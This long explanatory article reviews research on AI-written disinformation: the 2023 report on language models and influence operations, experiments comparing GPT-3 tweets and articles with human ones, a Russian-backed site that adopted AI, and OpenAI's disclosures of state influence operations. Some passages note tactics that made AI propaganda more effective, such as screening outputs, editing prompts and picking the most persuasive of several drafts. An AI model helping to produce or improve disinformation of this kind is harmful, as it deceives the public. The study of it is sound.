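# Do AI-generated falsehoods persuade as well as truths? The findings of disinformation researchers

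## The question, and the 2023 report on AI influence operations

Language models are AI systems that produce text in response to a written prompt. OpenAI released GPT-3, the model used in most of the early studies on this topic, in 2020. Researchers who study disinformation (false or misleading content, usually spread on purpose) soon began to ask how such systems would help the people who spread it. Since 2023 they have published experiments on how readers respond to true and false text from language models. The early experiments compared AI with human writers, and only the later ones test directly whether an AI can persuade people of a falsehood as well as of a truth.

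### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

The claim that "AI disinformation works" can rest on either of two comparisons. The AI-human comparison is between text from a model and text from a person, and the true-false comparison is between messages for a true claim and messages for a false one. Combining them gives four cells, and each letter below stands for the average effect of the messages in one cell.

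| | An AI writes the message | A human writes the message |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | A | B |
| **The claim is false** | C | D |

If an experiment finds that A is larger than B and C is larger than D, the AI has beaten the human writers in both rows, but we still don't know how C compares with A. Suppose the AI's messages shift belief by 10 points and the human ones by 6, whether the claim is true or false. Falsehood then persuades exactly as well as truth. If the false messages instead shift belief by only 4 points for the AI and 2 for the humans, and the true row stays the same, the AI still wins both rows, but truth persuades much better than falsehood. A headline saying that AI lies more convincingly than people do would fit either case.

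Filling all four cells is not enough to answer the question. If the true messages are about vaccines and the false ones about a flat Earth, a gap between A and C may come from the topics. The task given to readers also matters. A 2023 experiment covered all four cells with true and false tweets by GPT-3 and by humans, but it asked readers to judge whether the tweets were accurate, which is different from measuring persuasion.

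### What the experiments measure

An accuracy judgment is a reader's verdict on whether a text is true or false. Persuasion is a change in what people believe, measured against their own earlier answers or against people who did not see the message. Someone who already knows that the Earth is round will rate a tweet saying so as accurate, but the tweet won't change their belief. A reader may also find an article slanted and still become slightly more inclined to accept its conclusion.

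Studies of accuracy judgments often report a discernment score. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) defines discernment as the share of true headlines that participants believe minus the share of false headlines that they believe. Readers who believe 70% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones score 40 points. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) explains that the test needs both true and false items because a participant who rates everything as accurate would look perceptive if tested only on true ones. With both, that participant scores zero (100 minus 100). Some studies subtract average ratings instead of shares; *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) does so on a scale from 1 to 7.

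Truth advantage, unlike discernment, is a measure of the persuader. It is how much more often a persuader succeeds, or how much further they shift belief, when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, registered the hypothesis that such an advantage exists before they analysed their data. People with high discernment may sort bare headlines well and still be equally persuaded by arguments for true and false claims, because an argument supplies reasons that a headline lacks.

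Measuring persuasion also requires a baseline. If 40% of readers agree with a false claim after reading an article that supports it, some of them may have agreed anyway. Researchers estimate how many from a control group that sees no message on the topic. If 25% of the control group agree, the article raised agreement by 15 percentage points, whereas 40% would mean it had no net effect.

Many researchers instead measure the same people's beliefs before and after the message. But answers can drift by themselves, which particularly distorts comparisons between true and false messages. If belief in a claim rises by 3 points merely because people spend ten minutes thinking about it, an AI arguing for the claim will look 3 points stronger than it is, and an AI arguing against it will look 3 points weaker. The resulting 6-point gap has nothing to do with truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies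 unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued for or against it, and they ran no control group without a conversation. They justified this with earlier experiments of the same design, in which people who talked with the AI about an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs. That is a fair defence, though it relies on control groups from other samples.

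Jones and colleagues counted an advisor's success as persuasion only where it exceeded the level expected from luck. Participants chose between two answers, and on the trial that counted toward the results, the advisor always argued for the answer the participant had rejected. The researchers set the chance of switching by luck at (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This chance falls from one half for someone completely unsure to zero for someone certain.

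### Why truth might win, and why it might not

The argument that truth persuades better is that true claims are easier to support. The records, measurements and witnesses behind a true claim agree with one another because they describe the same events. Someone defending a false claim has to select, distort or invent evidence, and each invention may contradict something the reader knows or something the persuader said earlier. Jones and colleagues trace the idea to John Stuart Mill and, more recently, to the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. Costello and colleagues add that strong arguments move people more than weak ones, so when AI makes arguments almost effortless to produce, the side with the stronger arguments should persuade more people. On this view, AI persuasion would on the whole push people towards the truth.

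Falsehoods might instead persuade better, because a liar has more material to choose from. An honest persuader must rely on the evidence that exists, which may be thin, technical or full of caveats, while a liar can use any true fact that helps and invent the rest, such as a leaked memo, a clinical trial or a statistic that answers the reader's exact doubt. Readers in mid-conversation respond to what looks like evidence, and few stop to look up a figure. Costello and colleagues therefore allowed that AI might be even more persuasive for false beliefs than for true ones.

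According to the second argument, falsehood should have an advantage only when the defender of the truth is honest. If both sides may invent evidence, the result should be closer to a tie. Both arguments depend on whether ordinary readers can tell invented evidence from real evidence as they read, which needs to be tested by experiment.

### The January 2023 report

Before most of those experiments were run, the standard reference on the subject was a work of analysis, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023). Josh Goldstein, Girish Sastry, Micah Musser, Renée DiResta, Matthew Gentzel and Katerina Sedova asked how language models might change influence operations, meaning covert or deceptive efforts to sway the opinions of a target audience. The six came from the Stanford Internet Observatory, OpenAI and Georgetown University's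 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In October 2021 they gathered 30 experts on disinformation and machine learning for a two-day workshop, and they based the report on that meeting and a further year of research. They did not claim to speak for the participants.

The 2023 report describes conditions that are now out of date. The language models of 2022 became less coherent over long passages and could produce about 1,500 words at a time. The report noted that no free online tool could yet generate state-of-the-art text at scale. It listed the arrival of easy-to-use tools among the critical unknowns, though OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few weeks before publication.

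Goldstein and colleagues organized their forecast with a scheme from the disinformation researcher Camille François, which separates the actors behind a campaign, their behavior and the content they spread. On actors, they expected lower costs to draw in new propagandists and to favor firms that sell propaganda as a service. They pointed to a student who had submitted comments written by GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid program. Volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. On behavior, they expected larger campaigns and new tactics, such as chatbots that try to persuade people one at a time. They cited a field experiment in which researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. On some topics, legislators replied to both kinds at indistinguishable rates.

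The report's points about persuasion concerned the content of messages. Misused idioms, or the same text pasted across many accounts, often expose foreign propagandists. A language model could write fluently in the audience's language and word every post differently. It could also write a separate version of an article for each demographic group, which would be too expensive with human writers. These are reasons to expect AI text to be more persuasive than text written by a hurried propagandist in a foreign language, and they apply equally to true and false messages.

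The cost argument is exact enough to write down. Let a human write *H* posts an hour, let a human reviewer check *R* AI posts an hour, and let *p* be the share of AI posts good enough to use. If running the model costs next to nothing, the AI campaign is cheaper whenever

*R* / *H* > 1 / *p*

If one AI post in five is usable, AI saves labour only when a reviewer can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Someone who writes 10 posts an hour and reads 100 would get 20 usable posts from an hour of reviewing, at half the labour cost per post. This condition is easy to meet, which explains the 2023 report's confident prediction that propagandists would find language models useful. The calculation leaves out persuasion, because a post counts as usable if a propagandist would be willing to publish it, whether or not it changes anyone's mind.

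Goldstein and colleagues ran no persuasion experiment for the report. They wrote that their projections of the technology were "not intended as explicit forecasts" but a way to think about plausible futures, although their online summary is titled *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*. Their example of persuasive text was a set of AI articles that survey respondents had rated as credible as real news, but those ratings do not show that anyone changed their mind. They also cited a finding that people could distinguish GPT-3 news articles from authentic ones barely better than chance, which measures recognition rather than persuasion. Their evidence on persuasion itself came from an experiment, then still a working paper, that compared GPT-3 articles with real foreign propaganda.

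Goldstein and colleagues acknowledged that the effect of real campaigns is hard to measure, and one of their examples shows why. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the story that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory, and a 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans still believed it. They offered this as a case of traceable impact, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how many people believed the story because of the Soviet campaign.

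When the report was released, there was no evidence that anyone had used a language model in an influence operation, according to CyberScoop's January 2023 news story *Researchers*. In the same story, Goldstein warned against "threat inflation" and against assuming that every AI campaign would have a large effect. The story also cited a study, published that week, that found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russia's Twitter campaign around the 2016 US election and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. If human propaganda had so little measurable effect, AI propaganda that only matched it would have little too.

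The longest part of the report concerns countermeasures. Goldstein and colleagues divided the path from model to audience into four stages and listed ways to interrupt an operation at each:

- **Model construction:** developers could build models that keep more closely to the facts.
- **Model access:** AI companies could impose stricter rules on who may use their models and for what.
- **Content dissemination:** social media platforms could work with AI companies to identify AI text, for instance by checking suspicious posts against stored outputs.
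- **Belief formation:** schools and other institutions could teach people to check what they read.

The report endorsed none of these measures and found a weakness in each. Propagandists can move to a provider with looser rules, or to a model that anyone can download. Warnings that any account might be a bot may teach people to dismiss whatever they disagree with.

The 2023 report defines influence operations in a way that is "agnostic to the truth of the message", so the deception may lie only in who is speaking, as when government employees pose as local citizens. It also notes that most successful operations build on a "kernel of truth". Even a model that never produced a false statement could give a propagandist slanted posts, unfalsifiable ones, or accurate facts without their context. Costello and colleagues later distinguished the truth of each statement in an argument from the truth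 of its conclusion. The rows of the four-cell table refer to the conclusion. A campaign can belong in the false row even if nearly all its sentences are true, and some propaganda belongs in the true row, so measuring how well propaganda persuades does not by itself show how well falsehoods persuade.

Goldstein and colleagues also suggested that a skilled operator might persuade people better with a truthful model than with one that often produced falsehoods. They listed this as a risk of making models more truthful. Their conjecture concerned whether the statements in a message were true, regardless of the conclusion they supported, and they had no data to test it.

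## GPT-3 tweets compared with human tweets, true and false

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), of the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics, showed 697 people true and false tweets by both GPT-3 and ordinary Twitter users and asked which were accurate. Their preregistered main hypothesis concerned only false tweets, which they expected to be more credible when written by a machine than by a person. They counted any false or misleading content as disinformation, whether or not its writer meant to deceive.

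### The tweets and the quiz

The researchers began with 14 topics and dropped three (Bill Gates and population control, "inferior human races", and moral AI) because a Twitter search turned up too few usable tweets. That left climate change, evolution, the flat Earth, vaccine safety, vaccines and autism, COVID-19, COVID-19 compared with influenza, 5G and COVID-19, mask safety, antibiotics for viral infections, and homeopathy for cancer.

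For each topic, Spitale and colleagues asked GPT-3 for about ten true and ten false tweets, with prompts such as "Write a tweet to explain why climate change is real". GPT-3 produced a true tweet 99 of the 101 times it was asked for one, but a false tweet only 80 of 102 times. It produced a false tweet every time on climate change, vaccine safety, evolution and 5G, but only three times in ten on vaccines and autism. The researchers assume that GPT-3's training text contained more debunking of the autism claim than of the others.

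The human tweets came from a random sample of recent posts, up to 50 per topic. Spitale and Germani separately rated every human and AI tweet as true or false, counting a tweet as false if it contained any false statement. They then chose five tweets of each type (human true, human false, AI true and AI false) per topic from those they agreed on. This gave 220 tweets, 55 of each type, and each appeared as a screenshot under an invented user name.

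Facebook advertisements in October and November 2022 brought in 869 responses. The researchers removed 157 incomplete ones and 15 from people who finished too quickly to have read the questions. Most of the remaining respondents lived in English-speaking countries and held at least a bachelor's degree. Each respondent saw one randomly chosen tweet on each of 11 topics and judged whether it was accurate or misinformation and whether a real person or an AI wrote it. They knew they would get their scores at the end.

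### Results

| Type of tweet | Share judged correctly | Share taken as accurate | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, true | 0.72 | 72% | 29 seconds |
| GPT-3, true | 0.84 | 84% | 21 seconds |
| Human, false | 0.92 | 8% | 23 seconds |
| GPT-3, false | 0.89 | 11% | 20 seconds |

Both differences between GPT-3 and human tweets were statistically significant, and they are the basis for the title's claim that GPT-3 informs and disinforms "better".

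Respondents could not tell whether a person or GPT-3 had written a tweet. They attributed 63% of the tweets from each source to a person. For true tweets, the figure was 66% for GPT-3's and 67% for the human ones, and for false tweets it was 60% for both. *Artificial intelligence can seem more human than actual humans on social media* (Dolan, 2023) reports that Germani told PsyPost the most surprising discovery was that people often took AI text for human more readily than real human text. These averages don't support that claim.

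Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, also found that people could not distinguish human news text from text by six AI models, including GPT-4. But about 98% of the items were AI-generated, so fewer than 50 of the 2,318 judgments were of human text. The Zurich result is better evidence, even though that study used an older model.

### A larger gain for truth than for falsehood

Spitale and colleagues did not report discernment, the share of true items accepted minus the share of false ones, but their scores are enough to calculate it:

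- Human tweets: 72 − 8 = 64 points
- GPT-3 tweets: 84 − 11 = 73 points

Respondents separated truth from falsehood better when GPT-3 had written both. Acceptance was 12 points higher for GPT-3's true tweets than for true tweets by humans, and 3 points higher for its false ones. The pilot study, with 277 respondents, had shown the same pattern. The pilot scores in the preprint by Spitale and colleagues work out to differences of 14 points for true tweets and 3 for false ones, with discernment of 53 for human tweets and 64 for GPT-3's.

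The phrase "(dis)informs us better" gives equal weight to informing and disinforming. The University of Zurich went further in its press release, *GPT-3 Informs and Disinforms Us Better*, describing GPT-3 as good at producing "highly persuasive disinformation", although nine in ten readers had correctly rejected its false tweets.

Percentage points may overstate how much more true tweets gained, because so few people accepted the false ones to begin with. GPT-3 raised acceptance of false tweets from 8% to 11%, an increase of more than a third, and acceptance of true tweets from 72% to 84%, an increase of a sixth. Odds are a fairer scale for comparing changes near the bottom of the range with changes near the top. GPT-3 doubled the odds that a reader would accept a true tweet (from about 2.6 to 5.3) and multiplied the odds for a false one by about 1.4. True tweets still gained more on this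 scale, but by a smaller margin.

GPT-3's true tweets probably did better partly because they were clearer. The true tweets that respondents most often called misinformation included the bare statement "Vaccines are safe and effective" and a reply, shown without its conversation, about a stepmother who had died of cancer after trusting homeopathy. When asked to explain why something is real, GPT-3 tends to produce a self-contained explanation, and people read its true tweets eight seconds faster. The better results therefore don't necessarily show that readers were more willing to trust GPT-3's tweets, since they may simply have understood them better.

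### How much the three-point gap can bear

The finding about disinformation is based on very few tweets. Each of the 697 people judged 11 tweets, so each type of tweet received about 1,900 judgments and each individual tweet about 35. A gap of three percentage points between types is therefore about 60 judgments.

The supplement to Spitale and colleagues' paper lists two false tweets that more than three quarters of readers judged accurate. Both warn, in nearly identical words, that wearing a mask may make people feel safer than they are and neglect other precautions. The list omits who wrote them, but the matching wording suggests that GPT-3 produced both, and masks were one of the two topics on which respondents did worst with its false tweets. If GPT-3 wrote both, they account for more than 50 of the roughly 60 extra mistakes. The claim is also hedged enough ("may") that a sensible reader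 could accept it.

The results by topic also give little evidence that GPT-3 is generally good at deceiving people. On six of the 11 topics, including climate change, evolution and the flat Earth, respondents spotted GPT-3's falsehoods more reliably than human ones, though with only five tweets of each type per topic, some of those differences will be due to chance. When the researchers averaged the scores by tweet instead of by respondent, the overall difference between GPT-3 and human tweets was no longer significant. Averaging by tweet is the more relevant test for generalizing to other tweets, because having 697 respondents doesn't make up for having only 55 tweets of each type.

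The comparison was also uneven. GPT-3 was told to make a particular case, and the researchers discarded tweets that didn't make it. The human tweets came from random users who may not have been trying to convince anyone. A propagandist could also discard failures cheaply. If about four in five outputs are usable, the cost condition from the 2023 report requires only that reviewing a tweet be about 1.3 times as fast as writing one. But the experiment compares GPT-3 with the average Twitter user, and a professional propagandist might be more persuasive.

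The quiz format may have affected the answers. The pilot advertisement read "True or False? Organic or synthetic?", and every question reminded respondents that the tweet might be misinformation. Whether or not the quiz caused it, respondents were suspicious, since they wrongly rejected 22% of true tweets but wrongly accepted only 9% of false ones. People scrolling through a feed get no such reminder and may accept more of what they see. Respondents also saw the tweets without an account history, a profile picture or anything else that readers normally use to judge a source.

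The topics also helped respondents. Fact-checkers have spent years debunking claims that the Earth is flat and that vaccines cause autism, so most respondents could answer from what they already knew. They could not do that with a made-up report about a local candidate. The gap between true and false tweets (84% against 11% for GPT-3) is therefore little help in judging whether truth is more persuasive.

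The researchers did not measure persuasion. They had no control group and did not ask respondents what they believed about vaccines or the climate before and after reading the tweets. They did ask respondents to rate their confidence on a five-point scale. After the quiz, confidence in recognizing disinformation rose from 3.05 to 3.49, while confidence in recognizing AI text fell from about 2.7 to 1.70. In his interview with Dolan, Germani said that the real-world implications were not yet understood and called for larger studies on social media platforms.

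### Small differences at a large scale

Spitale and colleagues acknowledge that their large sample made small differences highly significant, and they describe the effect for false tweets as small. They argue that small differences still matter across huge numbers of posts, and that more capable models could widen them.

The first half of this reply applies to true tweets too. Suppose a million people each read one true and one false tweet, both written by GPT-3 instead of a human. At the study's rates, 30,000 more people would accept the false tweet and 120,000 more would accept the true one. The switch to AI would add more accepted falsehoods than accepted truths only if false tweets outnumbered true ones by more than four to one. The volume of false posts is the better reason for concern. If AI lets a propagandist publish a hundred times as many, the harm could be large even if each post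 is no more credible than a human one.

### The proposal that AI write and people check

Spitale and colleagues proposed that GPT-3 draft public health messages and trained people verify them. This reverses the usual plan, in which people write the messages and AI helps check them. The researchers had also asked GPT-3 to judge whether tweets were true or false. It recognized only 64% of the true tweets, compared with 78% for the human respondents. They did about equally well on false tweets (89% for GPT-3 and 90% for the respondents).

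The checking part of the proposal depends on the limits of a 2022 model, and the study tested no trained checkers. For the writing part, the researchers concede that outperforming random Twitter users is a low standard for a health agency, and they suggest comparing AI tweets with those of recognized public health institutions.

Later studies have come closer to that comparison, with mixed results. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages* (Xia, Song and Zhu, 2025), 60 people compared messages by GPT-4 and by humans about the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine. GPT-4's messages seemed more persuasive on some themes, such as side effects and stigma, and the human ones on others. In the experiment in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), British and Spanish participants placed more trust in vaccine articles that opposed the fake news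 when AI had written them.

A larger trial, *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), compared a chatbot with real government materials. It randomized 1,297 participants and measured parents' intention to vaccinate a child against HPV. Compared with no intervention, the official materials raised intention by 0.53 standard deviations, and two versions of a three-minute chatbot conversation raised it by 0.48 and 0.33. After 45 days, only the official materials still had an effect. The trial doesn't refute the Zurich proposal, because it tested a live chatbot rather than AI drafts checked by an expert, but it weakens the assumption that AI would improve on what a competent health agency already writes.

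### Later experiments with newer models

The Zurich team does not appear to have repeated the reader experiment with a newer model. Its follow-up, *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models* (Vinay, Spitale and colleagues, 2025), covered the same topics but measured only how often OpenAI's models produced false posts on request. For neutrally worded requests, the rate ranged from 67% for an older GPT-3 model to 99% for GPT-4. Modi (2026) tested six consumer chatbots and found that Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of request for health disinformation, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial vulnerabilities.

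In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) tried to replicate the finding about false text and got the opposite result. They showed 988 Americans ten false COVID-19 items by GPT-4 and ten by humans, without telling them that the items were false or that AI had written some of them. Participants judged 49.6% of the human items accurate, but only 36.3% of GPT-4's. They were willing to share about 12% of each kind.

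Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the type of text explains the reversal, because human tweets contain grammatical errors that reveal a human author and news items usually don't. The selection of material seems at least as important, since the side with the more favorable selection did better in both experiments. Bashardoust and colleagues took their human items from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact and from an earlier study of fake news, and false claims usually reach a fact-checker because they have already spread widely. They gave GPT-4 a one-line request for "an incorrect statement about COVID-19". In the Zurich experiment, the human tweets were a random sample, while GPT-3's had passed a screening.

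Americans who had no warning accepted between a third and a half of the false items, while participants in the Zurich quiz accepted about a tenth. The items, samples and answer scales also differed, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the warning. Still, the difference between the studies is far larger than the difference between AI and human writers in either one. Every item in the American study was false, so it can't provide a discernment score.

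Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, also tested both real and fake headlines from AI and from humans, in a survey across 27 European countries. Each respondent rated eight short headlines about the Russo-Ukrainian war, of which half were AI-generated and half were real. According to Politis' *Can You Trust What You See Online?*, about 27,000 people took part, and they judged nearly half of the AI headlines to be real, a slightly higher share than for the human headlines. Stefkovics and Gere call the differences between AI and human headlines minimal. Respondents consistently rated the fake headlines as less accurate than the real ones.

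## GPT-3 articles compared with real foreign propaganda

The Zurich experiment compared GPT-3 with ordinary Twitter users and asked readers only whether a tweet was accurate. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test, which compared GPT-3 with real foreign propagandists and measured how many readers came to agree with each. Josh Goldstein, the lead author of the 2023 report, ran it with four colleagues from Stanford University.

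### Six propaganda articles and their GPT-3 versions

The researchers started with six English-language articles of 151 to 308 words. Journalists and other researchers had traced them to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia, probably with state backing. Goldstein and colleagues summed up the main point of each article in one sentence, its thesis:

- Most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians.
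- US sanctions on Iran and Russia have helped Washington control businesses and governments in Europe.
- The US faked reports of a Syrian chemical attack to justify striking an air base.
- Western sanctions have caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria.
- The US carried out attacks in Syria to gain control of an oil-rich region.
- Saudi Arabia promised to help pay for the wall on the US-Mexico border.

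GPT-3 then wrote three articles on each topic. Its prompt contained the one or two sentences from the original article that made its main point, and three propaganda articles on unrelated topics as examples of style and length. The researchers rejected outputs only for being too short or too long.

The researchers surveyed 8,221 US adults in December 2021. Each person first rated their agreement with four of the six theses without reading anything on those topics. They then read one article on each of the other two topics and rated those theses. Each topic therefore had about 5,500 answers from people who had not read an article on it, the control group, and 2,700 from people who had. Because the survey assigned the topics at random, the difference between the two groups' answers is the effect of reading an article.

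| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the thesis | Gain over control group | Gain relative to real propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% | | |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points | 100% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% | 19.1 points | 83% |
| GPT-3, without off-message articles | 45.6% | 21.2 points | 92% |
| GPT-3, edited prompt | 46.4% | 22.0 points | 96% |
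| GPT-3, edited prompt and best of three | 52.7% | 28.3 points | 123% |

Unedited GPT-3 text raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, about 83% of the 23.0-point effect of real propaganda. Of every 100 people who would not otherwise have agreed, real propaganda persuaded about 30 and GPT-3 about 25. The effects were fairly consistent across political leanings, demographic groups and news habits.

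### What human help added

Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles did not make the intended claim. Removing them raised average agreement by 2.1 points, and the remaining difference from real propaganda was not statistically significant. The increase implies that the two had scored about 19 points lower than GPT-3's other articles on the same topics. That is roughly the whole effect of an average GPT-3 article, so these two probably persuaded almost nobody. Much of GPT-3's shortfall came from these two articles, and a propagandist could catch such failures by reading the articles before publishing them.

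For the edited prompts, the researchers corrected the English in the example articles and replaced the excerpt from the original with their own thesis sentence. GPT-3's articles then scored within one point of the real propaganda. But respondents rated that same thesis sentence, so GPT-3 had been given the exact claim to support, while the original propagandists may have had a slightly different point in mind. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure might favor GPT-3. As a check, they asked respondents whether the articles were trustworthy and well written, and GPT-3's did at least as well as the propagandists'. This makes it less likely that GPT-3's score depended only on matching the thesis, but it doesn't show how much the match helped.

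The 52.7% figure, the only one clearly above real propaganda, needs the most caution. The researchers used the survey results to pick the most persuasive article on each topic, so luck could have affected which one they picked. If the survey divided readers evenly among the articles, each had at most about 400 readers. With so few, the best of three equally persuasive articles would typically score about 2 points above their average. The propagandists also had only one article per topic, and the best of three human articles might have beaten 47.4% too. A propagandist could still use the method, but would need a test audience to find the most persuasive articles.

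### Persuasion, but no test of truth

Unlike the tweet quiz, this experiment had a control group, so it measured persuasion. Only 38.7% of readers called the real propaganda trustworthy, so it would have seemed mostly ineffective from credibility ratings alone, but it nearly doubled agreement with its claims.

The study had no matching set of true articles, so its results don't allow a comparison of truth with falsehood. The theses were also not all clearly false. Goldstein and colleagues describe only "several" as "either false or debatable". The claims about faked chemical reports and Saudi money are factual allegations that evidence could refute. The claim that sanctions caused a shortage of medical supplies is about causes, and a well-informed reader might agree with it for good reasons. Whether the claim about drones is true depends partly on whether "targeted" means aimed at or merely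 hit.

The experiment therefore compares AI-written and human-written articles, the two columns of the four-cell table, for a mixture of false and disputed claims. To estimate a truth advantage, the researchers would also have needed articles arguing for the opposite conclusions, for instance that the chemical reports were genuine.

### Is the effect too large or too small?

A gain of 23 points is very large for one short article. The topics probably helped, since few Americans are likely to have had a firm opinion on Saudi funding for the border wall. Readers with no prior view have little besides the article to judge by, and an article about abortion or a presidential candidate would probably persuade far fewer people. Goldstein and colleagues left the role of prior knowledge to future research.

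Respondents also had to read the articles they were shown, and the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes. Outside a survey, most people would never click on such an article, and many who did would skim it.

The survey asked for agreement immediately after respondents read the article, and some may have treated the question as a test of whether they had understood it. A later survey could not have cleanly measured how long the effect lasted, because the researchers rightly told everyone at the end that the articles came from propaganda sources and might contain falsehoods. This warning made the participants unlike people who encounter propaganda outside a study.

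These problems affect both the human and GPT-3 articles, so they cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on the comparison. They could still make the two effects look closer in relative terms than they are. If 10 points of each gain came from people repeating what they had just read, the real gains would be 13.0 points for the human articles and 9.1 for the GPT-3 articles. The GPT-3 articles would then be 70% as effective as the human ones, instead of 83%.

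Goldstein and colleagues argue that their estimates may instead be a lower bound on AI's relative persuasive potential, because newer models such as GPT-4 already outperformed GPT-3 on related tasks, and a propagandist could use AI to send people many differently worded articles with the same message. Both points are reasonable, but neither answers the objections. A better model doesn't make anyone read the article, and repetition only affects people who see the message more than once. Repetition would also strengthen human propaganda, so AI's advantage here is that it makes repetition cheaper.

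### A Russian-backed site before and after it adopted AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) went beyond the survey setting to study a real propaganda site, DC Weekly, which posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Its operators filled the site with news taken from elsewhere, under the names of fictional journalists, and used it to spread more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated an invented story about President Zelenskyy buying luxury yachts.

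Until September 20, 2023, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. They then had GPT-3 rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. They sometimes published GPT-3's notes along with the text. According to one note, the article favored Republicans and Trump and portrayed Democrats and Biden negatively.

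Wack and colleagues analyzed 22,889 articles posted between April and November 2023. After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. This comparison excludes a two-month lull just before the switch, which would have exaggerated the increase. The researchers acknowledge that other changes inside the operation may have contributed.

They also report that the site covered a wider range of topics. They measured this using entropy, which is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as an article mixes more of them. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so a typical article mixed more topics, though this doesn't necessarily mean the whole site covered more. The site did draw on a broader set of sources, and it wrote more about guns and crime even after the researchers adjusted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

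To measure persuasion, Wack and colleagues randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and tested them on 880 American adults. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their theses substantially above the baseline. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not significant. Readers also found the site about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

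The survey is reasonable evidence that the switch did not cause a large loss of persuasiveness, though it can't rule out a small one. It also asked respondents how far they agreed "with the author of the piece", which invited agreement. The older articles were mostly copied from other outlets, so the survey compared GPT-3's rewriting with partisan journalism rather than with text by the site's Russian operators. Like the 2024 experiment, it had no separate sets of true and false articles.

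### Persuasiveness per reader and the size of the audience

The number of people a campaign persuades depends on two quantities:

people persuaded = number of readers × effect per reader

The experiments estimate only the effect per reader. At the 2024 rates, an unedited GPT-3 article needs about 1.2 times as many readers as a human-written one to persuade the same number of people. If DC Weekly's readership had grown in line with its output, articles with 83% of the human effect would still have roughly doubled the number of people persuaded (2.4 × 0.83 ≈ 2.0). If the same amount of reading had been spread over more articles, the number would have fallen by about a sixth. Wack and colleagues counted articles rather than readers, so their figures don't show which is closer to what happened.

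OpenAI has published Breakout Scale ratings for the reach of influence operations that used its models. The scale runs from 1, for a campaign confined to a single community or platform, to 6, for one that triggers a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). None of the five operations that OpenAI disclosed in May 2024 scored above 2. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could produce more text and better translations but did not solve the main problem, distribution. A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 reached the low end of level 3, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

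On October 8, 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, OpenAI rated two operations much higher, giving a Russian campaign in Latin America a 5 and an Iranian one a 4. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, notes that the Russian campaign was the first level 5 campaign OpenAI had reported disrupting.

The Russian campaign's widest success involved deceiving people about who had arranged an event, and persuasive AI writing had little to do with it. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. In these, they claimed to have posed as education officials in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement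 killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

The same operators did use ChatGPT to make falsehoods, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). In one fake recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

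The Iranian operation offers a cleaner comparison because the same operators used ChatGPT to write both articles and social media comments. They placed almost 100 articles, under seven invented bylines, in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The comments, generated in batches, attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The two kinds of text differed in length and purpose, but the outlets' existing audiences probably explain much of the gap. A large following doesn't guarantee readers, though, and Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

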